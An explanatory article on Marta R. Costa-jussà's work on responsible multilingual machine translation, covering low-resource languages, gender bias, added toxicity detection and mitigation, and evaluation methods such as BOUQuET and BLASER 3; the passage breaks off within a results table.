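# Marta R. Costa-jussà on responsible multilingual AI and equity for low-resource languages

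## What does Costa-jussà say multilingual AI owes to speakers of smaller languages?

Marta R. Costa-jussà is a machine translation researcher who received her doctorate from the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona in 2008. *Virtual SORS*, a 2020 seminar notice from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, lists posts in Paris, São Paulo, Singapore, Mexico and Edinburgh, and more than 100 papers. In 2020 she also won a European Research Council Starting Grant of about 1.5 million euros for a translation project at UPC called LUNAR. By July 2022 she had co-authored No Language Left Behind, Meta's translation system for 200 languages (Costa-jussa, Cross and colleagues, 2022). Her papers have carried a Meta affiliation since then. The latest, *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, March 2026), covers translation for more than 1,600 languages and lists her at FAIR,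 Meta's AI research laboratory.

Most of what Costa-jussà has said in her own name about smaller languages dates from 2019 to 2021, and most of it is brief, in slides, talk abstracts and project descriptions. In these she asks that translation be about equally good in every language and that it not pass on stereotypes about the people in the text. She presents both as research problems that engineers can work on, and uses no word as strong as "owes". She does not argue that speakers have a right to good translation or that companies have a duty to supply it.

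### Why scarce data makes for poor translation

A modern translation system has two main parts, both neural networks. The encoder turns a sentence into numbers that represent its content, and the decoder uses those numbers to produce a sentence in another language. Both learn from parallel data, which means texts paired with their translations, usually sentence by sentence, rather than from handwritten grammar rules or dictionaries. Training adjusts the networks until their output is close to the human translations.

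Costa-jussà's 2019 slides, *Challenges and research directions in Neural Machine Translation*, use a toy example to show how much machine translation depends on the supply of translated sentence pairs. One system has English and Spanish versions of two sentences, about birds that can fly and dogs that sleep. It can combine them to translate "Birds sleep" correctly into Spanish, although that sentence was not in its training data. A Turkish–Basque system has only the sentence about flying. When given the sentence about birds sleeping, it produces only the Basque word for birds, because it has no example of the verb. She labels the English–Spanish supply "XXL" and the Turkish–Basque supply "XXS". Real systems train on far more than two sentences, but a system with little data still lacks examples of a great many words and constructions.

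A low-resource language is one with little data for training AI. Scimex's *Meta's AI can translate dozens of under-resourced languages*, a press summary of the No Language Left Behind work, adds that the data may exist but not be public or cheap. Alastruey and colleagues classify a language as low-resource if it has fewer than 1 million parallel texts, excluding synthetic ones. Researchers also use the term "underserved languages", which emphasizes speakers' lack of access to the full range of language technology more than the shortage of data.

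Machine translation can work poorly even between two large languages, because each pair needs its own parallel data, or text translated from one language to the other. The official description of LUNAR, published as *Deep learning algorithms to improve machine translation* in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, opens with the question of why translation works so much better between English and Portuguese than between Dutch and Spanish. Neither Dutch nor Spanish is a small language, but too little text has been translated between them. Speakers of Basque or Catalan face the same shortage in nearly every pair that includes their language.

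### From data to fairness, 2019 and 2020

The 2019 slides are subtitled "multilingual, unsupervision, fairness", a fair summary of her programme at the time. She first shows the field's successes, including Microsoft's claim to have matched human translators, and then asks whether machine translation is solved. She answers with the comparison between Spanish and Basque, and offers two ways forward. In a multilingual system, languages with little data can benefit from what the system learns from languages with a lot. Unsupervised training needs no translations, because the system learns from separate texts in each language and lines up their words by meaning.

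She then discusses gender bias in the data, using the example of Turkish, which has one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she". When a system translates "She is a doctor" into Turkish and back into English, "she" becomes "he". Under the heading "Towards Fairer Systems", Costa-jussà names two remedies. Data augmentation adds training examples to correct an imbalance. Debiasing algorithms adjust the numbers that represent words such as "nurse" and "programmer", so that an occupation is no closer to "he" than to "she". Her last comparison is with clinical trials, which have too few patients from racial and ethnic minorities. It suggests that she saw the shortage of Basque data and the mistranslated pronoun as related faults, both due to who is missing from the data, though she does not state the connection.

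In October 2019 Costa-jussà published *An analysis of gender bias studies in natural language processing*, a two-page comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and the only scholarly article considered here that she wrote alone. (Natural language processing, or NLP, is the branch of AI that deals with human language.) Costa-jussà (2019) states that AI systems "copy and amplify existing societal biases" and asks whether research on gender bias is moving towards a resolution. "Amplify" is the stronger claim, because if a system only copied its data, one could say that it just reflects society and leave society to fix the bias.

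She returned to the subject in an online seminar in June 2020. In the abstract, which appears in Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Gender Bias and Natural Language Processing* (2020), her two examples of gender bias are stereotyped translations and speech recognition that works less well for women than for men. The speech example is relevant to smaller languages because the unfairness is in how well the service works, rather than in how it portrays people. Speakers of low-resource languages have much the same complaint.

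Her clearest statement about languages came in October 2020, in a talk she gave twice within a week. IIIA-CSIC, a Spanish AI research institute that hosted one of the talks, published the abstract in its notice, *A Deep Vision of Lifelong Learning Multilingual Machine Translation*. Costa-jussà starts by noting that people rely on free commercial translation in everyday life. She asks why, after so much progress, quality is still much better from English to Portuguese than between spoken Dutch and Catalan, and she describes her work as "pursuing similar quality for all languages". She treats "the fairness challenge" separately and illustrates it with the word "doctor", which tends to be translated as male in languages that mark gender. So in 2020 she used "fairness" to refer to gender and treated the gap between languages as a matter of quality. The abstract does not call that gap unfair,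 although this would be a small step from what she says and a natural one given her later work.

"Similar quality" is also a demanding standard. A system comes no closer to meeting it by improving translation for languages it already handles well, even if its average score rises, or by adding hundreds of languages that it translates badly.

### LUNAR

LUNAR (Lifelong Universal Language Representation) grew out of AMALEU, a Spanish project that Costa-jussà led in 2019 and 2020. The idea is to pass every language through one common representation. Translating among ten languages takes ninety systems if engineers build one for each direction, but only ten encoders and ten decoders if the languages share a representation. An eleventh language then needs only one more of each. This makes adding a language cheaper, which matters most for languages that no company would pay much to add.

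UPC (2020) explained in its grant announcement why this should help minority languages in particular. The large companies use one encoder and one decoder for all languages, and languages that have contributed less data get poorer translations. LUNAR would give each language its own encoder and decoder. The announcement also lists three biases for the project to report and reduce: a geopolitical bias against African and Asian languages, among others; a gender bias; and a corporate bias, since much of the data comes from large corporations that influence vocabulary and content. The point about corporations is interesting given where she went next, but the wording is the university's, and she does not make the point in the abstracts of her talks.

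Her slides from the year before list drawbacks to both designs. She says the shared design allows transfer from high-resource to low-resource languages, at least where they use the same script, but harms the high-resource ones. Separate encoders and decoders, which UPC presented as a remedy for small languages, make it easy to add languages but, by her own analysis, lose the transfer that helps low-resource ones.

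The project's results partly answer this. According to CORDIS's *Lifelong UNiversal lAnguage Representation*, a report on the period to November 2023, the team's separate encoders and decoders beat the shared design by a significant amount and could take in new languages without retraining the rest. The team also connected speech to the system, and in tests on four languages the quality was similar to that of a system built for a single language pair. These are good results for the architecture, but the report does not break them down by how much data each language had, so it cannot show that speakers of the smallest languages gained.

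At Meta she has worked on the other option. No Language Left Behind, as Scimex describes it, learns to translate low-resource languages by drawing on what it can already do in high-resource ones. The system's aim is close to hers in 2020, but the technical means are quite different, so her commitment to similar quality should not be read as a commitment to any one design.

### The view from Catalan

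Catalan is the smaller language closest to home for Costa-jussà. In 2020 she wrote *Conversations around Artificial Intelligence from the Catalan Perspective* with Maite Melero Nogués, who led machine translation research at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. They interviewed three Catalans who had done well in AI: Cristian Canton of Facebook, Elisenda Bou-Balust of the start-up Vilynx and Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind. Most of the article consists of their answers, so the opinions in it are mostly theirs rather than Costa-jussà's.

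The interviewees make the most pointed remarks on language. Bou-Balust says her company built Catalan products from Spanish data and that the results were necessarily inferior. Canton wants large corporations to state publicly their strategy for smaller languages. Vinyals complains that AI work so far has been in English and for Americans, and insists that AI has to reflect the world's diversity. He also says people should not fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, but the article doesn't show whether Costa-jussà shares this view.

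The two authors' own claims are more modest. They are "very interested in the health of the Catalan language" in a future dominated by AI, and they ask what has to happen for AI to communicate in Catalan. They conclude from the interviews that the next generation of systems will need less data, which they call "good news for Catalan". This hope matches the unsupervised training in Costa-jussà's 2019 slides, but it has held up only in part. Languages may need less data than they did, but somebody still has to collect it. In 2026, Alastruey and colleagues, including Costa-jussà, found that adjustments late in training do not make up for a lack of highly multilingual data in the earlier stages.

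### Saying what is harmful, and to whom

Costa-jussà's most developed statement on ethics is *How to Write a Bias Statement* (Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2021). It explains what the organisers of a workshop series on gender bias in NLP wanted from the "bias statement" they required in every paper for the 2020 workshop. They also gave each paper a reviewer with a background in the humanities or social sciences to comment on the statement. Costa-jussà helped to organise the series and was still doing so in August 2024, when Basta, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2024) introduced that year's proceedings.

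The central demand is that authors say which behaviour of a system is harmful, how, and to whom. They should also state the values behind that judgement. The two broad categories of harm in the guidance come from earlier work. Allocational harm occurs when a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, for example when recruitment software trained only on men ranks women below similarly qualified men. Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, portrays it less favourably than others or fails to recognise that it exists.

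Hardmeier and colleagues consider it inadequate to say that biased word representations can lead to biased systems and contribute to social injustice, because this doesn't specify what a system does or whom it harms. One of their better examples concerns toxic-language filters that treat African-American English and mainstream US English differently. Such filters stigmatise a way of speaking, may drive its speakers offline, and leave them with more of the burden of dealing with the filter. (In the printed sentence, the filter judges mainstream English to be more toxic, which is evidently a slip, since the harms listed all fall on speakers of African-American English.) The guidance ends with a model statement from a paper that Costa-jussà wrote with Christine Basta and Noe Casas, on systems that associate occupations with one gender. They describe the harm as a false message about what men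 and women are able or allowed to do, and say explicitly that they want systems to counteract existing imbalances.

The reason for asking authors what harm they fear is partly practical. Unless they say, no one can tell whether a proposed method reduces it.

By this standard, her statements on gender are more complete than her statements on language. "Dutch to Catalan works worse than English to Portuguese" identifies a behaviour and, roughly, a group, but in her public case for smaller languages she does not specify what the speakers lose. They might misread a medical leaflet, give up on Catalan and use Spanish, or merely put up with clumsy sentences, and each would require a different measurement. A talk abstract is hardly the place for this detail, though, and the guidance was for papers on gender.

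### Which claims are hers

Nearly all of Costa-jussà's work since 2022 has come from teams, so it should be credited with some care. Her name comes first in Meta's announcement of No Language Left Behind, and Scimex accordingly credits the work to "Marta Costa-jussà and the No Language Left Behind (NLLB) team". But the first names on the list are in alphabetical order, from Costa-jussà through Cross and Heafield to Licht, so her position is not evidence that she led the project.

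The *Omnilingual MT* paper is more helpful because it ends with a statement of who did what. Costa-jussà was co-technical lead with David Dale. She led the overall direction for evaluation and was the "main driver" on five pieces of it, including BOUQuET, a multilingual test set for translation, and OmniTOX, a model that detects toxic language. Claims about how to test translation in many languages can therefore fairly be linked to her, although colleagues also had leading roles. Charles-Eric Saint-James developed OmniTOX, and Christophe Ropers led the linguists. The statement credits others, including Dale, Belen Alastruey and Eduardo Sánchez, with training the models. The paper's closing call for "genuinely inclusive language technology" comes from the whole team. She signed it, and it fits what she said in 2020, but it is weaker evidence of her own priorities than a talk she gave alone.

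Costa-jussà has herself stated that she aims for similar quality across all languages and for fairness with respect to gender. None of her individual statements from 2019 to 2021 names reducing toxicity as a goal, or groups quality, fairness and toxicity as the three things a multilingual system must get right. That grouping is a reasonable inference from what she has chosen to measure. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues, 2022) checked translations from English into 164 languages for added toxicity, meaning toxic content that was not in the source text, and classed it as a critical error because it can harm users. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues, 2023) extended an English collection of sentences for detecting demographic bias to 50 languages.

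## How do harms change when AI works outside English?

In an example of added toxicity from a 2022 study by Costa-jussà and colleagues, a Meta system translated "gangly" in "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into Catalan as *malparit*, roughly "bastard". The opposite error is deleted toxicity, where an insult in the source disappears. Costa-jussà's teams regard both as serious but mostly measure added toxicity. García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-Jussà (2024) argue in *ReSeTOX* that added toxicity damages users' trust more, and Alastruey and colleagues say that in their experience users find it the bigger problem. Neither team cites a user survey to support this. It is plausible, though, because the person who typed a polite sentence often can't read the translation and may get the blame for it. Deleted toxicity can also harm people, for example when a threatening message reaches a moderator in softened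 form.

### The 2022 measurement

To measure how often translation adds toxicity, the 2022 team chose sentences likely to trigger it. These came from HolisticBias, an English collection that puts nearly 600 descriptors of people, across 13 demographic categories, into simple sentences such as "I am a disabled parent". The team translated all 472,991 sentences into 164 languages with a No Language Left Behind model. They then searched the output with ETOX, a tool that flags any sentence containing an entry from a list of toxic words in that language. ETOX found nothing toxic in the English originals.

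Depending on the language, between 0% and 5% of the translations contained added toxicity, and all but 13 languages were below 1%. Six were above 2%: Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. All of these except Indonesian and Tswana are low-resource by the paper's definition, and the authors conclude that the worst rates tend to occur in low-resource languages. Six languages are weak evidence for this, and four out of six means little without knowing what share of all 164 is low-resource. The maximum is 5% because the team removed languages above that level, judging their wordlists faulty. They also left out 27 languages in which ETOX cannot reliably separate words, including Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, so the study has no figures for some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers.

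A language's rate of added toxicity had almost no correlation (−0.06) with its translation quality, as measured by chrF. This automatic score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the characters in a translation match those in a human one. The team had to measure quality on a different set of sentences, but the result suggests that developers who watch only quality scores could miss added toxicity.

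Excluding nonsense descriptors, toxic translations were most common for descriptors of sexual orientation (1.5%), followed by gender and sex (0.7%) and ability (0.4%). In about three-quarters of the toxic translations, an insult replaced the word describing the person.

Native speakers then checked every flagged sentence in eight translation directions.

| From English into | Sentences flagged | False alarms |
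|---|---|---|
| Kinyarwanda | 5,264 | 313 |
| Basque | 4,802 | 45 |
| Spanish | 1,827 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 1,192 | 427 |
| French | 898 | 1 |
| Catalan | 158 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 49 | 29 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 0 | – |

Most of the toxicity detected was real, except in Simplified Chinese and, to a lesser extent, Persian. Basque had about 30 times as many confirmed cases as Catalan, and Catalan had far fewer than Spanish, so the size of a language is a poor guide to its risk. Some of the difference may come from the wordlists, which are more sensitive in some languages than in others.

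The check for missed toxicity was weaker. Linguists read up to 300 unflagged sentences per language and found toxicity in fewer than 3%, but their instructions were to count only other forms of words already on the list, such as a missing plural, and to ignore anything else they found offensive. The check therefore tested whether the lists covered a language's grammatical forms, but it could not measure how often toxicity was missed because an insult was not on the list at all.

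To look for causes, the researchers also used ALTI+, a method that estimates how far each translated word depends on the source sentence rather than on the words already translated. They treat a source contribution below 40% as a sign of hallucination, meaning output that draws little on the source. For example, one French translation of "I love being chubby" contained a vulgar noun that matched nothing in the English. Among translated words that corresponded to a descriptor, about 54% of the toxic ones fell below the threshold, against 45% of the others. Hallucination therefore contributes to the toxicity, but nearly half of the toxic words look more like ordinary mistranslations, as with "gangly". The risk of toxicity was about double the average (0.60% against 0.30%) where the source contributed little and the translation of the descriptor also varied with the noun beside it. The researchers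 present this as a partial explanation of toxicity, not as a way to detect it.

### From wordlists to shared embeddings

ETOX covers 200 languages, and anyone can look up which word triggered it. But it can't detect a threat made entirely of polite words, such as "it would be a shame if something happened to your family", an example from the labelling instructions for its successor, *MuTox*. For *MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024), people labelled short speech recordings as toxic or not, with 20,000 recordings each in English and Spanish and 4,000 in each of 28 other languages.

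They then trained a small classifier, MuTox, on sentence embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that an encoder produces for a sentence, and this encoder has learned to give similar numbers to sentences with the same meaning, whatever their language. From labelled English and Spanish examples, the classifier learns which combinations of numbers go with toxicity. Because a Swahili sentence gets similar numbers to its English equivalent, the classifier can score it without having seen a labelled Swahili example, which is called zero-shot transfer. This worked nearly as well as training on all 30 languages, which improved results by only 2% on average. MuTox doubled ETOX's F1 score from 0.19 to 0.38, out of a maximum of 1. F1 is high only if a detector catches most toxic sentences and raises few false alarms, so MuTox still needed much improvement.

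OmniTOX, the 2026 version, keeps this design but uses an encoder that covers more than 1,600 languages. Alastruey and colleagues report a mean ROC AUC of 0.86, against 0.80 for MuTox. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic sentence higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. A version trained only on English and Spanish still reached 0.82, which is encouraging for languages with no labelled data.

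The 0.86 comes from 30 languages, however. They include Catalan, Estonian and Swahili, but only Indonesian from the six with the highest rates in 2022. The authors acknowledge that performance on the other 1,570 or so is unvalidated. Even among the 30, scores range from 0.97 down to 0.66, so in the worst case the classifier ranks about one pair in three the wrong way round. English and Spanish make up about 40% of the training data, which the authors say may bias the classifier towards Western norms. The encoder was also not trained to preserve differences in toxicity. This could matter a good deal, because an encoder that groups text by meaning may place a slur close to a neutral word for the same group.

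Another approach is to translate the text into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from FAIR and two universities, compared the best such combination with the best available classifier that worked directly in the original language but was trained on data unlike the test data. Translating first did better in 13 of 16 languages. It also did better than classifiers trained on data like the test data in three of the seven languages that had one. The benefit grew with the amount of text available in a language and with the quality of the translation, so the method may widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages, as the authors acknowledge. Translation may also add toxicity or hide it, as Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen point out in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026).

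### Removing toxicity during translation

In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2024) tried to correct the output without retraining the system. Their method, MinTox, uses ETOX to check each finished translation for toxic words. If ETOX finds one, MinTox checks the source. If the source is clean, MinTox bans the word and makes the system translate again. Insults already in the source stay, since a faithful translation should contain them.

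MinTox removed between 25% and 95% of added toxicity, with little effect on overall translation quality. It did best on text, where it cut the rate of added toxicity from 0.41% to 0.03% for HolisticBias sentences translated from English into 144 languages. It did less well on speech output, because it controls only the written stage and the system may alter words when it turns text into sound.

These percentages are partly circular, because the same wordlist is used to choose which words to ban and to measure whether the ban worked. The paper's examples show how this can mislead. One system translated "hunky grandma" into Catalan with *idiota*. After the ban it produced *burra*, literally a female donkey, which is also an insult but wasn't on the list. In another case, the translation of "hearing-impaired girl" changed from an obscenity to nonsense. A manual check is more reassuring. Among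 the Spanish translations that ETOX had flagged, the number that a native speaker confirmed as toxic fell from 826 to 59, plus 17 that ETOX missed after the correction. The paper suggests that much added toxicity comes from failure to translate rare words. If so, translating those words better would remove the insult and correct the meaning, whereas a ban at best removes the insult.

### What the 2026 rates measure

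Alastruey and colleagues use OmniTOX to test their new translation models for added toxicity. The classifier gives each sentence a raw score, z, which converts to a probability of being toxic. A score of 0 means 50%, and negative scores mean less. Since the classifier gives generally higher scores in some languages than in others, the team subtracts the language's average score, μ, on the non-toxic sentences of the BOUQuET test set. Added toxicity is then the difference between the two adjusted scores:

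Δ = (z of translation − μ of its language) − (z of source − μ of its language)

The team flags a translation if Δ exceeds a threshold and the probability that the translation is toxic, from the unadjusted score, exceeds 0.20.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that harmless sentences average −5.0 in English and −3.5 in the target language. An English sentence scores −4.6, which is 0.4 above its average, and its translation scores −1.0, which is 2.5 above. The difference, Δ, is 2.1. If the threshold is 1.5, the translation meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because a score of −1.0 corresponds to a probability of about 0.27, so the team would flag it. If the translation had scored −1.5, Δ would be 1.6, still above the threshold, but the probability would be only 0.18 and the team would not flag it.

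Across 207 languages, the team flagged fewer than 1.5% of each tested system's translations, including those from two older systems. The team concludes that none of the systems adds meaningful toxicity and that all reliably preserve the toxicity of the source text.

That is more than the test can show. The team set the thresholds so that about 5% of BOUQuET's harmless sentence pairs would exceed them, then tested the systems on translations of the same material. A rate below 1.5% means that, when the input is bland, OmniTOX rarely scores the output as much more toxic than ordinary text. Some of the flagged sentences may well be false alarms. The test cannot show whether the systems preserve toxicity, because the source contained none, and it gives little evidence about the kind of sentence that caused trouble in 2022. The researchers note that BOUQuET may not be good at triggering added toxicity.

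The rates were also higher for translation into English (0.25% to 1.10%) than out of it (at most 0.07%). This could mean that output in other languages is safer, or equally that OmniTOX is better at recognising toxicity in English. The 0.20 condition may contribute to the difference, since it uses the unadjusted score and is harder to meet in languages where the classifier tends to give low scores.

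The figures of "up to 5%" in 2022 and "below 1.5%" in 2026 do not show that the problem has shrunk, because they come from different sentences, detectors, languages and translation systems. The first is also for the worst single language, while the second is an average over many. The choice of sentences alone makes a large difference. When the 2022 team checked translations of FLORES-200, a much smaller set of formal sentences, native speakers confirmed four toxic cases in Kinyarwanda, one in Simplified Chinese and none in the other languages they examined.

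*Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2025), which Costa-jussà co-authored, reports a more demanding test that used sentences about demographic groups in seven languages besides English. In a No Language Left Behind model, it found added toxicity of up to 1.7% with ETOX and 2.3% with MuTox. Results for Indonesian were again among the worst. Alastruey and colleagues say this dataset could replace BOUQuET in future toxicity tests.

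### Gender

Some harms are nearly invisible in English. "I love being a disabled veteran" could come from a man or a woman, but a Spanish translation usually has to choose. Multilingual HolisticBias, the 2023 dataset, therefore includes both masculine and feminine human translations wherever the English is ambiguous. With these, Costa-jussà and colleagues could measure two things. Translations from English scored almost 8 points higher on average against the masculine versions than against the feminine ones, and translations into English were almost 4 points better when the source was masculine. (These are points of spBLEU, which counts matching fragments of words.)

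Tan and colleagues explain a flaw in the earlier dataset. "I am a wealthy person" becomes *soy una persona rica* in Spanish, which is grammatically feminine even if the speaker is a man, because *persona* is a feminine noun. The earlier test would count that as a bias towards women. The 2025 gender test avoids this by keeping only English sentences that have both a masculine and a feminine translation. Its dataset is also much larger, at about 6 million sentences in eight languages, because linguists translated the sentence patterns, nouns and descriptors separately and a program combined them.

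The bias remained, with translations into English scoring 3.88 chrF points higher when the source was masculine. Because the source sentences differ only in gender, this is a gap in translation quality, and a woman who writes about herself in Italian gets a somewhat worse English translation than a man does. Translations from English scored 12.24 points higher against masculine references than against feminine ones. This second gap measures how strongly the system leans towards the masculine when the English leaves gender open. It may overstate the bias a little, because the dataset includes masculine plurals that some languages also use for mixed groups.

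Both results are averages over French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, four large and closely related languages. They are not direct evidence about low-resource languages, and the method doesn't work for Indonesian or Vietnamese, where these sentences have no masculine and feminine forms. The paper's bias statement, a kind of statement Costa-jussà helped to promote, describes the quality gap as an allocational harm. One remedy the paper suggests is to tell users when the system has had to supply a gender that the source does not specify.

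### Whose idea of toxicity?

All these toxicity figures depend on somebody's judgement of what is toxic, as Costa-jussà's teams acknowledge. The MuTox paper calls toxicity inherently subjective, dependent on the recipient's experience, and says the team chose its categories "arbitrarily". The 2022 study warns that most of its wordlists are translated from an English list and so contain English-centric elements. A translated list will include the local equivalents of English insults but may miss insults that have no English equivalent.

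This is a problem even in widely spoken languages. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system that rewrites abusive text politely. The paper cites "vale pico", a vulgar South American expression for "worthless", as an example of toxicity the system misses. Spanish has plenty of data, but much of it comes from places where people don't use the phrase. The paper also found that the lack of a clear definition of toxicity made errors worse, particularly in political text.

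The best evidence from a locally built test comes from Singapore. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 safety filters on 1,341 examples in Singlish, the local English-based creole, and on translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil made with help from local language experts. Some of the examples came from web forums. Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool, had an average F1 of 28% and only 1% in Tamil. Another filter, WildGuard, fell from 86% on standard English tests to 47%. The filters missed harmful text and also flagged harmless text. For example, Singlish speakers say "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is the city's metro) to express frustration, but most of the filters treated it as a serious risk of self-harm. Chua, Tan and colleagues worry that people whose ordinary speech sets off filters will feel pushed to use standard English.

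The test is harder than everyday use because the team wrote about a fifth of the examples to fool existing filters. Language models also supplied most of the labels, though these agreed well with human experts. Two of the 13 filters scored about 82% on average, so filters need not do badly on local speech. The study did not include MuTox or OmniTOX, so it is unknown how they would do. Shared embeddings should work well for insults that have a close equivalent in English or Spanish. They are least likely to help with harmful local expressions whose words look harmless, or with harmless ones that sound alarming. Both probably require labels from people who use the language.

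## How can quality be measured fairly across hundreds of languages?

Nobody can show that a system translates a language badly without a test in that language. A translation test set is a collection of sentences, usually with human translations to compare the output against. Developers tend to improve what they can score, and speakers of an untested language get no warning when a new model translates it worse. Most languages are untested. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, audited 51 multilingual benchmarks and found that they covered only 219 of the world's 7,000 or so languages.

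### From 200 languages to five levels of data

In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues aimed to evaluate translation quality for every language covered by their model, NLLB-200. They built FLORES-200, in which professional translators put the same English sentences into about 200 languages. Because the content is the same, researchers can test translation between any two of the languages, which gives 40,602 directions for the 202 languages the model covers. NLLB-200 scored an average of 44% higher than the previous best on BLEU, a measure of how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. Since this is an average, some languages may have barely improved.

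Another weakness of FLORES-200, inherited from its predecessor, is that all its text was originally written in English. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) describes an entry standard under which reviewers had to score a language's translations at 90 or more out of 100. When *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) had people recheck four languages in FLORES+, a later version, the translations fell below that standard. The annotators found many of the English sentences too specialised or too tied to one culture to translate naturally, even into Japanese. NLLB models did best on the FLORES+ sentences in Jinghpaw, a language of northern Myanmar, but did poorly on Jinghpaw stories and conversations. Models trained on text from the community did better on the stories and conversations but worse on FLORES+, so a test set can misrepresent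 how well models translate a language.

The label "low-resource" had become too coarse. A single threshold of 1 million sentence pairs groups a language that has 900,000 pairs with one that has 50. Alastruey and colleagues keep that threshold and add three more, based partly on where the quality of their own translations changed. They count "documents", most of which are single sentences.

| Resource level | Parallel documents | Languages in BOUQuET | Languages in the Bible test |
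|---|---|---|---|
| High | more than 50 million | 23 | 25 |
| Mid | 1 million to 50 million | 72 | 71 |
| Low | 40,000 to 1 million | 79 | 172 |
| Extremely low | 1,000 to 40,000 | 48 | 1,289 |
| Zero | fewer than 1,000 | 53 | 4 |

A Bible translation plus one other source comes to roughly 40,000 documents, so the Bible is probably nearly all the parallel text available for most languages in the "extremely low" row.

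The levels predict quality only roughly. Some languages with almost no data score well, probably because they closely resemble a language with plenty of data. A few with more than 1 million documents score badly, which the team attributes to poor or narrow data or to a rare script. Labels can also be wrong, as when a text in an Arabic dialect is labeled simply as Arabic.

### A test that does not begin in English

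For *BOUQuET* (Andrews, Artetxe and colleagues, 2025), linguists wrote new paragraphs in French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish, with Egyptian Arabic added later. They also supplied the English versions. The team gave them a list of features to include, such as different word orders, tenses, grammatical genders, slang and emojis. The text covers eight domains, including fiction, dialogue, social media and how-to guides, whereas FLORES-200 draws on Wikipedia, news and travel guides. Because the linguists wrote the text specifically for *BOUQuET*, models are less likely to have been trained on it. This protection will weaken now that most of the set is public, although the team planned to keep 522 sentences hidden at first.

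Translators also receive context. In many languages, the translation of "Are you ready?" depends on whether the speaker is addressing a man, a woman, a child, an employer or a crowd, which the English does not show. BOUQuET therefore keeps each sentence in its paragraph and adds notes on the people involved, the tone and the register (the style that suits the situation). Without these notes, a translator has to guess, and a system that guesses differently loses points even if its translation is equally valid.

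A pivot language is the larger language from which a translator works. English is the usual choice, but Andrews and colleagues point out that people who speak both Guarani and Spanish are much easier to find than people who speak both Guarani and English. Alastruey and colleagues explain that the people most fluent in a small language are often older and also speak their country's official language. Their grandchildren, who moved to the cities, may know English but have a weaker command of the small language.

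The team's experience supports this. Suppliers who relied only on English charged more, produced poorer translations and failed to deliver much of the work. French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish were the most useful pivot languages. The paper gives no figures for these differences. By March 2026 BOUQuET had reached 275 language varieties from 56 families. Community efforts had fully translated 18 of them, and the team paid suppliers for the rest.

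### What human raters judge

A good translation may use different words from the reference, so human judgement remains the standard. Under MQM, the most detailed scheme, raters mark every error with its type and severity, but people trained to do this are hard to find for hundreds of languages. The evaluation team, directed by Costa-jussà, instead started from XSTS, a five-point scale for how fully two sentences share a meaning. A score of 1 means the sentences have little in common, 3 means they match apart from unimportant details, and 5 means they are equivalent down to nuance.

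Their version, XSTS+R+P, adds register (R) and paragraph (P). If a system turns "What's up, dude?" into the Spanish for "How are you, sir?", the translation can score no more than 2, even though both are greetings. A sentence also loses marks if it is fine alone but clashes with its neighbours, such as by switching between formal and informal "you". Three people rate each sentence, and the median is the sentence's score. The score for a paragraph is the harmonic mean of its sentence scores, which gives extra weight to bad sentences. For example, scores of 5, 5 and 1 give 2.1, while an ordinary average would give 3.7.

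Raters agreed more often under the new rules. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, averaged 0.80 over 14 directions, compared with 0.57 for XSTS and 0.44 for a simplified MQM. Some of the improvement may have come from the team sending work back when raters disagreed too often. The 14 directions include Swahili and Lingala, which the team counts as mid-resource, but no languages from the lower levels. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found that human annotators agree much less on low-resource pairs and when they mark errors in detail. This supports using a simple scale, but it is also a reason not to expect 0.80 for Tzotzil or Wolof.

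Raters are instructed to ignore minor grammatical errors that do not affect understanding. The scale therefore measures whether a translation preserves the meaning, so a clumsy one can still score well.

### Estimating quality without a reference

Met-BOUQuET, the collection of ratings made this way, covers 161 translation directions, 118 of them without English. Rating every new model like this would cost far too much, and many languages have no reference translations. BLASER 3, the team's automatic substitute, needs only the source sentence and the translation.

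It uses the same encoder as the toxicity detector OmniTOX. If s is the list of numbers that the encoder produces for the source and t the list for the translation, BLASER 3 joins four lists end to end:

[s ; t ; |s − t| ; s × t]

The third holds the differences between the two, position by position, and the fourth holds their products. A small network turns the result into a predicted rating. It learned from 1.6 million human-rated translations, in 204 directions, and from 10 million artificial examples. To make the artificial examples, the team had five systems translate sentences that already had reference translations, and scored the output with MetricX, an existing metric that uses the reference. They then removed the references so that BLASER 3 would learn to predict the scores without them.

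The team tested how closely each metric's ranking of translations in a given direction matched the ranking by human raters. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. In this comparison, "high" means only the top resource level, and "low" means all the levels below it.

| Direction | BLASER 3's best correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| High to high | 0.62 |
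| Low to high | 0.58 |
| High to low | 0.47 |
| Low to low | 0.49 |

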